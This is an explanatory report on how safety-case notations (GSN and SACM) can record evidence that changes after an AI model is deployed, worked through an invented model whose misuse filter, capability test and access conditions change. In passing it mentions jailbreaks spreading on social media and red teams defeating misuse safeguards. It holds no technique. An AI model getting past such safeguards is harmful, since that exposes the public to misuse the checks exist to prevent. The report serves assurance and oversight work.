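# Representing safety arguments whose evidence changes after an AI system is deployed

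## What is a safety case, and how can its evidence change after deployment?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually to persuade a regulator or a customer to let the system operate. Researchers have recently begun drafting them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues name three ingredients: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments about security and other properties.

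A test result describes a system on the day of the test. People then use the system, often for years, while its makers modify it and its surroundings change. A safety case that was sound when it was approved can therefore become unsound even if nobody edits it.

### The parts of an argument

Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, use an insulin pump as an example. Their safety argument starts from a top claim, a statement that is either true or false, that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. To support this claim, the engineers list the credible hazards and argue that the design deals with each, which gives one lower claim per hazard. Each lower claim rests on an evidence item, such as a test report or a fault tree (a diagram of the component failures that could combine to produce the hazard).

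Two other parts are easier to overlook. "Routine use" means one thing for a child at home and another for a patient on a ward, so the engineers have to define it. That definition is context: it fixes the scope within which they assert the claim. The argument also depends on the list of hazards being complete. If the engineers simply take that for granted, it is an assumption, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company.)

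Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, writes a single step of such an argument in this logical form:

p1 AND p2 AND … AND pn IMPLIES c

Here c is the claim and each p is a lower claim or an evidence item. The step establishes c only if every premise is true, but losing a premise does not make c false. If the fault tree turns out to contain an error, the pump may still be safe, and its makers have only lost a reason for saying so. Someone deciding whether to withdraw the pump needs to know whether the claim has turned out false or has only lost its support.

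Most real steps are also weaker than IMPLIES suggests. Rushby calls them inductive, meaning that the premises give strong reasons for the claim but don't guarantee it, partly because nobody can test every path through even moderately sized software. An inductive step is therefore open to challenge by a counter-claim or counter-evidence aimed at some part of the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes such challenges in the argument from the start and calls them defeaters. A successful challenge defeats the claim, evidence item or link it targets.

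### Drawing an argument and storing it

Early safety cases presented the argument in ordinary prose. Rushby quotes three York researchers who reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument. A notation, which is a set of symbols with rules about how they may connect, solves this problem for a human reader. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is one widely used example. Goemans and colleagues chose a visually simpler one, Claims Arguments Evidence.

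A metamodel specifies what kinds of record an argument may contain, what information each record holds and which records can refer to which, so that software can check, convert or exchange arguments. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, found that several tools for drawing GSN diagrams had each defined their own metamodel, so one tool might be unable to import another's work. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), maintained by a standards body called the Object Management Group (OMG), is the proposed common format. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal release, and a beta of version 2.4 dated September 2026.

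The distinction between a graphical notation and a metamodel is a little blurred, since SACM now includes a graphical notation and GSN has a published metamodel, but it still matters when evidence changes. A reader will understand "see weekly audit" in a diagram, but a program can't find the audit from those words. A file can also hold an expiry date that doesn't appear in the diagram an approver signs.

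### Why most safety cases stood still

Rushby's history of safety cases starts with the British nuclear industry, which began using them for design in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957. Legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that the law should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Chemical plant accidents at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people, and at Seveso in Italy led to a European requirement for safety reports on hazardous sites. According to Fenn and colleagues, people commonly trace safety cases to the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster, which reported in 1990.

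The offshore oil industry still used an older permit system in 1988, when the Piper Alpha platform exploded and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, and according to Rushby, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade. That is encouraging, but the figure cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of any other changes the industry made after the disaster.

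Explicit arguments were added to safety cases later. In the late 1970s, engineers were preparing a British safety case for a reactor design with a computer-based shutdown system. They had no good way to fit computers into the usual narrative, so they began to require an argument explaining how the evidence met the goals.

In most of these settings, a system needs a safety case before it can operate. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that this is true of new British defence, nuclear and rail systems, which need one before approval. Safety case writers therefore have little operating experience to draw on. Kelly and McDermid point out in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* that these writers typically rely on predictions of how the system and its operators will behave, and conclude that later updates are almost inevitable even if neither the system nor the rules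 change. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) summarise the traditional attitude that an argument that needs updating after operation begins was invalid in the first place, which gives people who hold this view a good reason not to update the case.

Under Britain's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, an operator can wait up to five years after a safety case is accepted before thoroughly reviewing it, and up to five years between later reviews, unless the regulator orders an extra one. Safety cases are also hard to revise. Kelly and McDermid, drawing partly on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, describe changes that look trivial but turn out to matter, knock-on effects that are hard to spot in long documents, and assumptions that nobody wrote down.

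The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the judge who led the inquiry, lists a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. For example, they described old aircraft as designed and ignored their age, and the finished documents were left on shelves. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case in 2004–05 missed the fatal hazard to begin with, so the accident is not a clear example of evidence becoming outdated. But very few of the people who operated the aircraft knew that the safety case existed, so they had little chance of correcting it.

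AI developers would have to work much faster than this. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that updates its model and filters every 24 hours as people find ways around them. Its red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, keeps working after release. The developer also commits to correcting the deployment within a month of noticing that risk is rising towards its limit. Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary placeholder, but it is one sixtieth of the offshore interval. How to keep the written argument up to date is unsettled. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update after deployment as a subject for research, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) still reports a lack of unified standards and robust automation for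 managing changing evidence.

### Three kinds of change

Kelly and McDermid give examples of what can undermine a safety case during a system's life: a new regulation, a redesign, a decision to run a plant past its planned lifetime, failure data that contradict the original estimates, and gradual changes in operators' habits. Three kinds of change matter most, grouped by what a safety case's author would have to write down to prepare for them.

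The first is live data, where each new reading makes a claim somewhat more or less believable. For example, a safety case might include an estimate of how often a component fails, and operators can then count the actual failures. The author knows in advance that this data will come and can choose a threshold for it.

The second is expiry, the point at which people may no longer rely on an evidence item. A good week of data can restore confidence, but expired evidence stays expired until someone repeats the work or justifies extending its life. Expiry has three causes:

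- Time passes. An aircraft wears out, so an old inspection means less each year.
- The system changes. A test of last month's version may not hold for this month's.
- New knowledge appears. Researchers might discover a better way of drawing out a model's abilities, which would show that an earlier test had underestimated them.

Elapsed time differs from the other causes of changing evidence because a stored AI model does not wear out, but the world around it changes, including the tools that people connect to the model and the methods that attackers share. An expiry date on a model test therefore mostly allows for system changes and new knowledge that nobody has noticed yet. There is little basis for choosing the date, which may be far too generous or needlessly strict. To support their claim about new forms of cyberattack, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the developer monitors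 the threat landscape and will revise the safety case when it shifts.

The third kind is a conclusion that holds only under conditions. The claim about the insulin pump covers only routine use, so Fenn and colleagues want a separate argument that actual use stays close to the definition of routine use, with evidence such as hospital procedures, training materials and follow-up of some patients every three months. A condition can also fail unnoticed. Kelly and McDermid describe a warning buzzer in train cabs. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. An argument that relies on drivers heeding the buzzer then fails, even though the equipment works as before.

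Some conditions can be restored after they lapse, as when a patient goes back to using the pump properly, but others cannot. Goemans and colleagues observe that a developer cannot effectively take an openly released model offline, because others can copy and redistribute it. An argument that depends on being able to switch the model off therefore cannot be restored once copies are in circulation.

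### An invented example: Model M

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer offers a model, M, through an online interface, so customers can send requests and receive answers but never get a copy of the model. The top claim is that M's cyber-misuse risk is acceptably low, meaning the risk that someone uses M to help carry out cyberattacks. The argument has three supports and needs all of them.

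| Support | Claim | Basis | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | M solves at most 10% of a fixed set of hard attack tasks | A test dated 1 March 2026, with a life of 180 days | The test expires on 28 August 2026 |
| B | The misuse filter misses at most 1% of prohibited requests | A weekly audit on 1,000 requests that reviewers have labelled as prohibited | Twenty audits show 4 misses each, and the next shows 18 |
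| C | The weights are not public and customers cannot fine-tune M | The way the developer offers M | The developer opens fine-tuning to customers |

A model's weights are its learned numbers, and fine-tuning means training the model further, here on a customer's own data. Support A resembles the argument of Goemans and colleagues, who reason from what a model cannot do. Support B resembles that of Clymer and colleagues, who reason from the strength of the safeguards. Neither support would be enough for M on its own. A model that solves a tenth of the hard tasks could still be somewhat useful to an attacker, so the filter has to catch requests that would exploit this ability. The filter offers little protection if people can run their own copy of M without it, or retrain M for attack work.

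The example also assumes that the tasks resemble real attacks and that the audited requests resemble what misusers send. Goemans et al. and Clymer et al. include the corresponding points in their arguments, and a real safety case would need to defend them.

The audited miss rate was 0.4% for twenty weeks and then rose to 1.8%, above the 1% limit. The cumulative rate is still below the limit, at 0.47% (98 misses in 21,000 requests). Claim B does not specify whether the limit applies to each week or to the cumulative rate, so it is unclear whether B has failed.

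From 29 August, the developer has no current evidence for Claim A because the test has expired. The claim may well still be true, since the expiry doesn't indicate a problem with M.

Opening fine-tuning makes C false. It also weakens A, whatever the date, because the test measured M as it stood on 1 March, and a customer's retrained version is a different, untested model. A diagram with three separate branches would show no line from C to A, so a reader could easily miss the effect on A.

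These events suggest five questions to put to any notation or metamodel:

1. Can it point to live data? The author of B needs to refer to the audit results as they arrive, along with the 1% limit, and not just to the last report on file.
2. Can it date its evidence? The test behind A needs a start date and an end date, and preferably a note of what would end its life sooner.
3. Can it state conditions? Support C has to appear in a form that a person or a program can check against the way the developer actually offers M.
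4. Can it carry a change upward? When A loses its test, some rule has to determine what becomes of the top claim, and the result should differ from the one that follows when C turns out false.
5. Can it keep a history? Buhl and colleagues imagine a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, appearing on social media, and a response team turning to the safety case from the day of release. That team would need to see what the argument was on that day and what has changed since.

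## What can Goal Structuring Notation say about changing evidence?

GSN can represent all of Model M's safety argument, including the links between its supports. But it has no separate field for a date, a threshold or a data source, so an author has to write these into the text of the boxes. GSN can also mark a claim as defeated by a challenge, but it has no fixed rule for how this affects the claims above it.

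SCSC published Version 3 of the standard on 4 May 2021, and its official web page, *Goal Structuring Notation*, lists no successor. Part 1 contains the binding definitions, and Part 2 contains guidance, including most of what SCSC has written about change.

### Elements and links

A GSN diagram consists of boxes of text joined by arrows. SCSC defines six core elements.

| Element | Shape | What it presents |
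|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim that forms part of the argument |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of the inference between a goal and the goals that support it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an evidence item |
| Context | Rounded box | A reference to background information, or a statement of it |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
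| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for including or wording something as the author did |

The notation has two kinds of arrow. SupportedBy, with a solid head, runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions beneath it, or from a strategy to goals. InContextOf, with a hollow head, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. If G1 has SupportedBy arrows to G2 and G3, the author is asserting that G2 and G3, if both true, are enough to establish G1. The definition of SupportedBy does not cover the case where G2 is false.

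Under SCSC's rules, a solution only names an item of evidence, using a noun phrase such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". The goal above it has to state what the evidence shows. If the document that the solution refers to changes, the diagram stays the same and still looks complete.

A context or an assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, so authors need not repeat it lower down. This suits conditions of use, because an assumption about how the developer offers the model, placed at the top of M's argument, would cover every claim in it. A justification applies only to its own element.

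The diagram may not contain loops. A goal can have several parents, but it cannot support itself, even indirectly. For example, M's developer could not cite the audit as evidence that the filter works and also cite the filter's decisions as evidence that reviewers labelled the audit requests correctly. Because there are no loops, a program that follows a change in evidence upward from claim to claim will always finish.

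### Model M in GSN

Here is one way to write M's argument using only the core elements.

| Element | Kind | Text | Supported by | In context of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G0 | Goal | M's cyber-misuse risk is acceptably low | S1 | |
| S1 | Strategy | Argument over M's ability, its misuse filter and access to it | GA, GB, GC1, GC2 | As1, As2 |
| GA | Goal | M solves at most 10% of the hard attack tasks | S2 | Con1 |
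| S2 | Strategy | Argument by carrying the March test result forward | GA1, GC1, GC2 | Con2 |
| GA1 | Goal | M solved at most 10% of the tasks on 1 March 2026 | SnA | |
| GB | Goal | The misuse filter misses at most 1% of prohibited requests | SnB | Con3 |
| GC1 | Goal | M's weights are not public | SnC | |
| GC2 | Goal | Customers cannot fine-tune M | SnC | |
| SnA | Solution | Attack-task test report, 1 March 2026 | | |
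| SnB | Solution | Weekly filter audit log | | |
| SnC | Solution | Description of how the developer offers M | | |
| Con1 | Context | List of hard attack tasks | | |
| Con2 | Context | The test result has a life of 180 days, to 28 August 2026 | | |
| Con3 | Context | Definition of prohibited requests | | |
| As1 | Assumption | The tasks resemble real attacks | | |
| As2 | Assumption | The audited requests resemble what misusers send | | |

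Claim C has become two goals because SCSC allows only one claim per goal. Claim A has also split, because SCSC recommends that the goal directly above a solution state a property of the evidence itself. GA1 does this in the past tense, so it will stay true whatever happens to M later. GA is about the present. S2 is the step from GA1 to GA, and the 180-day limit applies to that step.

GC1 and GC2 sit under S2 as well as S1. These extra arrows link C to A, which a diagram with three separate branches would not do. But GSN does not require them, and an author who had never thought about fine-tuning would have drawn an equally well-formed diagram without them.

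The author could instead write C as two assumptions attached to G0. These would cover claim A automatically, but the author could not attach evidence to them. GSN's modular extension allows a possible compromise, which is to put a goal in the context position and support it with its own argument elsewhere. However, SCSC describes that arrangement as a substitute for a justification, and justifications do not apply to the argument below, so it is unclear whether a condition written this way would cover A.

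### Replacing parts of the argument

The pattern extension is for writing reusable arguments. An author can leave an element uninstantiated, with a placeholder in curly brackets for a detail to be added later. The author can also mark a branch as optional, repeated or a choice, such as any one of three supporting goals. SCSC expects authors to resolve all of these before they deliver the argument, except in templates, which Version 3 introduced. In a template, the author draws a repetitive piece of argument once and supplies a table of values. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes from Version 2, raises the possibility that tools could fill in the diagram from the table automatically.

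This is probably the closest GSN comes to reading data. M's developer could write a template goal, "The filter missed {n} of 1,000 prohibited requests in week {w}", and add a row to the table after every audit. In the twenty-first week, a tool would draw a goal reporting 18 misses and place it under GB, beside the twenty goals that report 4. The diagram would be well formed, but nothing in it would show that the new goal counts against the claim it is supposed to support.

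Modules are pieces of argument that people can maintain separately. A goal in one module can rest on an "away goal", an exact copy of a claim whose supporting argument is in another module. It can also rest on a contract, which records how goals in one module support goals in another and whether their contexts agree. A contract lets an author replace the supporting module without rewriting the argument that relies on it. SCSC anticipated such changes and gives planned product improvements and reconfiguration as examples.

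Suppose that the developer puts the argument for GA in a module of its own and retests M in September. A new module replaces the old one, and someone works through the contract:

- Do the goals match?
- Are the contexts compatible?
- Do the cross-references point to elements that exist?
- Is the support sufficient?

SCSC gives the example of a goal that must hold seven days a week but is supported by an argument that covers only Monday to Friday. In M's case, the September test might have used an easier set of tasks, and these checks give a reviewer a good chance of noticing the difference. A person does these checks when the argument changes. Contracts that software evaluates while a system runs are a separate proposal.

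SCSC's guidance on configuration management is a single paragraph about versions of modules. If every document cites its supporting documents by version number, one revision forces revisions to all the documents linked to it, and modules that support each other can set off a chain of updates. SCSC suggests listing the relevant version of each module in one overarching document, which the developer can tie to a particular version of the product. The response team for M could use this list to find the argument that applied on release day. The list would not show them whether an evidence item had changed, because a new audit log saved under the old name would leave the module versions unchanged.

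### Recording doubts and challenges

An assurance claim point is a small solid square on an arrow, or on an element that refers to a document. It links to a separate argument for having confidence in that arrow or document. In SCSC's version of the insulin pump example, a square on the pump's design documentation links to an argument about whether the document is trustworthy, including whether it is the correct version. Another square, on the arrow between the documentation and the top claim, links to an argument about whether the document is appropriate, since patients might have altered their pumps. The argument is that no tampering has been reported and that the pump's own checks would very probably reveal it.

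M's fine-tuning problem is much the same, because the March test accurately describes a system that customers may since have changed. A square on the arrow from GA to S2 could link to the full argument for still relying on that test. That argument could sensibly discuss how quickly attack methods improve. But the square has no field for a level of confidence, so the argument looks the same on 27 August as it did in March.

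Version 3 also introduced the dialectic extension, which lets people show challenges to an argument in the diagram. According to SCSC's slides, part of the motivation was Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. A dashed "challenges" arrow runs from a goal (a counter-claim) or a solution (counter-evidence) to any element or any other arrow. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross on the target to mark it as defeated. Others can challenge the challenge, and if they defeat it, the original target loses its cross.

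The three events in M's history would go in different places:

- **The expired test.** SCSC warns authors against challenging a solution that is valid in its own right when the real problem is how the argument uses it. The March report is as accurate as ever, so the challenge belongs on S2.
- **The bad audit.** The week with 18 misses is counter-evidence against GB. Anyone who thinks the 1% limit applies to the cumulative rate can challenge it in turn by citing the figure of 0.47%.
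- **Fine-tuning.** The announcement that customers can now fine-tune M is counter-evidence against GC2, and it is hard to see what could counter it.

A real strength of GSN is that it lets a reader distinguish a claim that has turned out to be wrong, marked by a cross on GC2, from one that has lost its support, marked by a cross on S2. Placing the cross takes some care, however, because GSN treats all the SupportedBy arrows beneath a goal as one indivisible inference, so nobody can challenge a single arrow in a group. If M's argument had left out S2 and connected GA directly to the goals below S2, the person recording the expiry would have had to add a strategy first.

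Goal Structuring Notation does not fully settle what a challenge means. In the worked example in Part 2, drawing a challenge defeats its target at once, but SCSC adds that another process might treat the challenge only as a doubt to resolve later. The notation has no mark for a claim in doubt, so two teams could draw the same diagram and mean different things by it. SCSC also acknowledges that it defines "rebuttal" and "undercutting", two standard terms for types of challenge, in incompatible ways in different sections, and promises to fix this in the next version.

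### What happens to the parent of a defeated claim

Part 1 has no rule for this. In Part 2, SCSC calls it "a matter for expert judgement" and expects authors to rework the argument more often than they mark the defeat further up.

SCSC works through two cases. In one, a challenge defeats the strategy that connects a goal to the two goals beneath it. The experts consider the upper goal true anyway, so it gets no cross, but it needs new support before the argument is final. In the other, a challenge defeats one of several goals that support a parent. The parent remains valid, but it and everything that relies on it have weaker support. SCSC compares this to an argument that loses its field evidence but still has evidence about the product and the process used to build it. GSN has no symbol for weaker support, and SCSC suggests that authors explain their decision in the text that accompanies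 the diagram.

It is reasonable to leave the decision to people, because a program that rejected every claim above an expired test would reject many systems that are still safe. But the experts cannot record in advance whether a claim would survive the loss of a support. M's argument needs all of its supports, while the parent in SCSC's example can manage without one, and the two look identical in a finished diagram. The symbol for "two out of three" is only for use in patterns, so authors have to remove it before delivery. Part 1 also specifies that when two strategies support a goal, the goal needs both lines of argument, which is hard to reconcile with SCSC's example.

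A tool that follows the standard therefore has little to automate. gsn2x, an open-source program that draws GSN diagrams from text files, supports only part of the standard. Its *Standard support* lists patterns as not planned and contracts as unsupported. According to *Dialectic Extension*, the manual's page on challenges, users mark each defeated element by typing "defeated: true" next to it. One example on that page follows SCSC's illustration of challenges that were successfully countered. It still marks two goals as defeated after the challenges against them have failed, although SCSC's text restores both to valid. The slip is small, but similar ones are likely whenever people set each mark by hand.

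### The five questions

The table below applies the questions from the first section to M's diagram.

| Question | Where the answer goes in the diagram | What software can read |
|---|---|---|
| Can it point to live data? | SnB names the audit log, and the 1% limit is in the text of GB | That GB has a solution |
| Can it date its evidence? | The dates are in the text of Con2, GA1 and SnA | Nothing about dates |
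| Can it state conditions? | GC1 and GC2 are ordinary goals | Which claims rest on them |
| Can it carry a change upward? | A person adds crosses and explains them in the narrative | Which claims lie above a cross, but not whether they survive |
| Can it keep a history? | The author can leave old challenges in place and list module versions | Module versions, if somebody maintains the list |

GSN has become slightly less suited to live data. Older diagrams sometimes contain a "criterion", a symbol for the standard that a goal has to meet, such as 85% test coverage. This symbol would have suited the 1% limit. SCSC now discourages it, along with several other old symbols, on the grounds that a suitably worded context does the same job. That is true for a human reader, but software that could have looked for a criterion now has to find a number somewhere in a sentence.

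GSN's rules do not forbid a solution from referring to a log that changes every week, but SCSC's advice assumes more stable evidence. SCSC advises authors to cite the precise section of an evidence item instead of the whole document, which is awkward when the relevant entry does not exist yet.

SCSC asks that an argument reflect the true state of the evidence "at the time of writing". It recognises that evidence can go stale, for example when it relates to a different version of the system or depends on assumptions that no longer hold. It tells authors to be honest about such limits, narrow their claims accordingly and, where possible, support a vulnerable claim with more than one evidence item. It also tells reviewers to question a claim about new software that rests on tests of an old version. This is good advice for people who are already looking at the argument, but it doesn't give anyone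 a reason to open M's argument on 29 August.

GSN represents conditions better than dates, because the conditions GC1 and GC2 are part of the structure and a program can list everything that depends on them. GSN cannot check whether either condition holds in the service that customers actually use.

How much of an argument's history survives depends on how the team records changes. SCSC suggests several ways to preserve old challenges, including version control, a separate module and layers that a reader can hide. It also allows a team to record only the final outcome and discard the intermediate states, but the team would then struggle to reconstruct what it believed about M on a given day.

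### Giving the diagram a checkable meaning

Two groups have tried to make arguments like this more precise. In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) translated the binding part of the standard into a web ontology, a formal description of kinds of things and their relations that software can reason about. They went through the whole document three times and traced each sentence to its counterpart in the ontology. The ontology has 468 assertions and 58 rules, and it lets people search a GSN argument much as they would search a database.

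Under some of the rules, a change to one element also changes another. If an assumption is not valid, the software marks any element stated in the context of that assumption as not valid too. Suppose "Customers cannot fine-tune M" had been an assumption attached to G0. Once someone marked it invalid, the software would mark G0 invalid without further human judgement. The rules do not automatically carry favourable changes from one element to another in the same way.

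Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues give a simplified companion rule that if an assumption is not true, any element stated in its context is not true. At least in this simplified form, the rule goes too far. Under SCSC's definition, the author only asserts the claim in a context where the assumption holds. When customers gain the ability to fine-tune M, the argument for G0 fails, but the risk might still be acceptably low. A developer who followed the rule would lose the distinction between an unsupported claim and a false one, which the dialectic extension can keep.

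OntoGSN also adds a flag for elements in doubt, filling a gap in GSN's own symbols. To test the ontology, the team wrote fifteen questions that engineers, domain experts and auditors might ask, and turned them into queries. One query finds solutions added more than 180 days ago. This matches the life of M's test, so the query would find SnA, though not necessarily on the right day. It compares a cutoff with the date recorded for the solution. If that is the date someone added the report to the argument, a report added three weeks late would look current for three weeks too long. The query also applies one age limit to all the evidence, and somebody has to run it. It only lists old solutions, so GA keeps its status until a person acts on the list.

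Other questions are closer to handling live data, such as how to attach a new file to certain goals every 30 days, or how to add a challenge to a goal as soon as an adversarial sample (an input designed to make the model fail) appears among the evidence. Other researchers derive such challenges from the safety argument itself and check them at runtime. The OntoGSN team checked the ontology for contradictions and sought comments from GSN's maintainers, among others. These are reasonable tests of an ontology, but they don't show whether it helps people keep a real safety case current. OntoGSN also doesn't check what the statements mean, so it would treat "M solves at most 10% of the tasks" and "M solves at most 90% of the tasks" the same way.

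*Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for building and judging safety cases. The method uses Claims Arguments Evidence instead of GSN, but its conditions for a complete argument would work equally well for a GSN diagram. Every branch must end in evidence, an assumption, a residual risk (a remaining doubt that the safety case's authors accept) or a reference to another completed argument. Every challenge to the argument must also be either refuted or identified as a residual risk.

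Under this rule, M's safety case becomes incomplete as soon as someone challenges S2 on 29 August. It stays incomplete until the developer refutes the challenge, most obviously by repeating the test, or accepts it as a residual risk. Nobody has to work out which other claims the defeat affects, because one open challenge anywhere makes the whole case incomplete. This is much stricter than GSN, and it prevents a team from leaving an awkward challenge unresolved in the diagram indefinitely. It is also rather blunt, because an expired test, the opening of fine-tuning and a minor quibble about one week's audit all have the same effect. The rule also depends on someone raising the challenge, since the case remains complete if nobody does.

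The exception for residual risks could become a loophole, since a developer in a hurry might accept the expired test. Bloomfield and Rushby try to prevent this by requiring that all residual doubts be assessed and that any risk that is more than negligible be eliminated. This requirement might allow a delay of a few days before a retest, but it should rule out letting customers retrain M for attack work.

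They also ask for a sound argument, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. GA probably can't meet this standard while people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. A claim with an end date, such as "M will solve at most 10% of the tasks until 28 August 2026", has a better chance, because the developer only has to rule out surprises within that period. But the end date would appear only in the claim's wording, so software would need a separate record of it to detect when the claim lapses.

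## What can the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel say about changing evidence?

SACM stores an argument as records with named fields, so software can find an evidence item, the claims that depend on it and some of its dates. But the formal version, 2.3, has no field for the date when evidence expires, and no rule for what happens to a claim when its support fails. The 2.4 beta addresses both, mostly in optional parts of the specification. Both versions are only file formats, so other software has to read the data and track the dates.

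### The parts of a SACM file

A SACM file has an argument, the artifacts that the argument cites, and the terminology both use. An artifact is a piece of information, such as a plan, a specification or a test result, and it can serve as evidence. Each part has its own kind of package. OMG expects people who exchange a complete case to wrap everything in an AssuranceCasePackage, which can contain further packages. One complete case can serve as evidence in another, so M's developer could cite a data centre's security case as a single item.

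These are the classes (kinds of record) that matter most for changing evidence:

| Part | Class | What it records | Example from Model M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Claim | A statement that is true or false | The misuse filter misses at most 1% of prohibited requests |
| Argument | ArtifactReference | The argument's pointer to an artifact | A pointer to the audit log |
| Argument | AssertedInference | A link from claims to a claim they support | From the March result to the claim about M's present ability |
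| Argument | AssertedEvidence | A link from an ArtifactReference to a claim | From the audit log to the claim about the filter |
| Argument | AssertedContext | A link that limits a claim's scope or gives it a precondition | The ability claim holds only while customers cannot fine-tune M |
| Artifact | Artifact | An evidence item, with its version and date | The March test report |
| Artifact | Property | A characteristic of an artifact | The score in the March report |
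| Artifact | Event | Something that happened to an artifact, with a date | The creation of the report |
| Artifact | Activity | A piece of work, with start and end times | The March test itself |
| All parts | ImplementationConstraint | A requirement on any element that an author builds from a template | Each weekly audit claim must name its week |

The terminology part contains Terms, Expressions and Categories that group them. A Term can point to a definition stored elsewhere. If every claim about M used the same Term for "prohibited request", software could list the claims to review whenever the developer changed the definition. In a GSN diagram, someone would have to search the text of the boxes to find those claims.

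SACM treats each link in the argument as a separate assertion, since the link's author asserts that the support is good. A link can therefore have a status, and evidence or claims can count against it. On 29 August, a reviewer could mark just the link from the March result to the present claim as defeated. In GSN, the reviewer might first have had to add a strategy to put the cross on.

### What version 2.3 can record

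| Question | What 2.3 offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Can it point to live data? | A record called a Resource gives an artifact's path or web address | Which number to read, how often, and the limit |
| Can it date its evidence? | Dates for an artifact's creation, for events and for activities | A date when the evidence stops counting |
| Can it state conditions? | One claim can be a precondition of another | A standard way to test the condition |
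| Can it carry a change upward? | An author can mark a claim or link as defeated | A rule for the claims above it |
| Can it keep a history? | Events log what happened to an artifact | An equivalent log for claims |

Version 2.3 of the metamodel is better than GSN at stating conditions. An author can state that a claim holds only where another claim is true, and can support the second claim with its own evidence, which GSN doesn't allow for an assumption. "Customers cannot fine-tune M" could therefore be a precondition of the ability claim and have the developer's description of the service as evidence. But OMG's definition doesn't mention claims further down the argument, so the author may need to repeat the link for each claim that depends on the condition.

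Defeat is more awkward to represent. Version 2.0 of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018) gave each claim and link a single status field, which version 2.3 still has. The field can hold only one value at a time: "asserted", "needsSupport", "assumed", "axiomatic", "defeated" or "asCited" (the element takes its status from the one it cites). When somebody marks an assumption as defeated, the file no longer shows that it was an assumption.

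An author can also attach a claim about another claim, for example about how much confidence it deserves. Such a claim serves a similar purpose to GSN's assurance claim points, and it also lacks a field for the level of confidence.

M's developer could fill some of these gaps with tagged values, name-value pairs that OMG provides so that users can add their own fields. The developer could add "validUntil: 2026-08-28" to the March report and "limit: 1%" to the claim about the filter. This would probably work well inside one company, but another company might call the same field "expiryDate", and its software would then ignore M's field. SACM exists largely to avoid such mismatches between tools, so tagged values are a poor place for something as important as an expiry date.

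SACM 2.3 has other problems with exchange between tools. OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF* is the issue list of the task force revising the standard. In it, David Wheeler of the Linux Foundation reports that a diagram can show an explanation attached to an inference without there being a clear way to store it. He also found that a 2022 machine-readable profile of SACM contained none of the formal constraints in the specification's text. One of these requires the source of an AssertedEvidence link to be an ArtifactReference. A tool that relied on the profile alone could accept a bare claim where the standard requires evidence.

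### How evidence lost its end date

SACM originally included expiry dates for evidence. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2012), a beta of version 1.0, merged two earlier specifications, one for arguments and one for evidence. The evidence part had three timing properties. AtTime was a time stamp, StartTime was the date an item became valid, and EndTime was the last date on which it was valid. An item could have only one start and one end, and the end could not come before the start. M's March report would have had a StartTime of 1 March and an EndTime of 28 August, and software could have checked the EndTime against the current date.

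The beta also distinguished revocation from expiry. OMG described revocation as the stronger of the two, because revoked evidence was no longer admissible in support of an argument. Suppose M's developer discovered in June that M's training data had included the answers to the attack tasks. The developer would revoke the March report at once, although its 180 days had not run out. By contrast, a report that expires in August is still an accurate record of what happened in March.

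Evaluators could also rate from 0 to 100 how strongly an item supported a claim, note whether the information was uncertain, plausible or reported as fact, and label a document as obsolete. The ratings could have dates too, so a reader could see that somebody rated the strength of the March test at 80 in March and 40 in July.

While the two specifications were being merged, Emmet (2011) asked in *Incorporate 10.2.5 AtTime (p39) in a coherent way into merged SACM metamodel* what should happen to the time stamp. The task force called it useful and kept it unchanged. Version 2.0, from 2018, had different evidence classes, with a date for the artifact, a date for each event, and start and end times for activities. An activity's end time records when the work finished, which doesn't help in deciding when its result is out of date.

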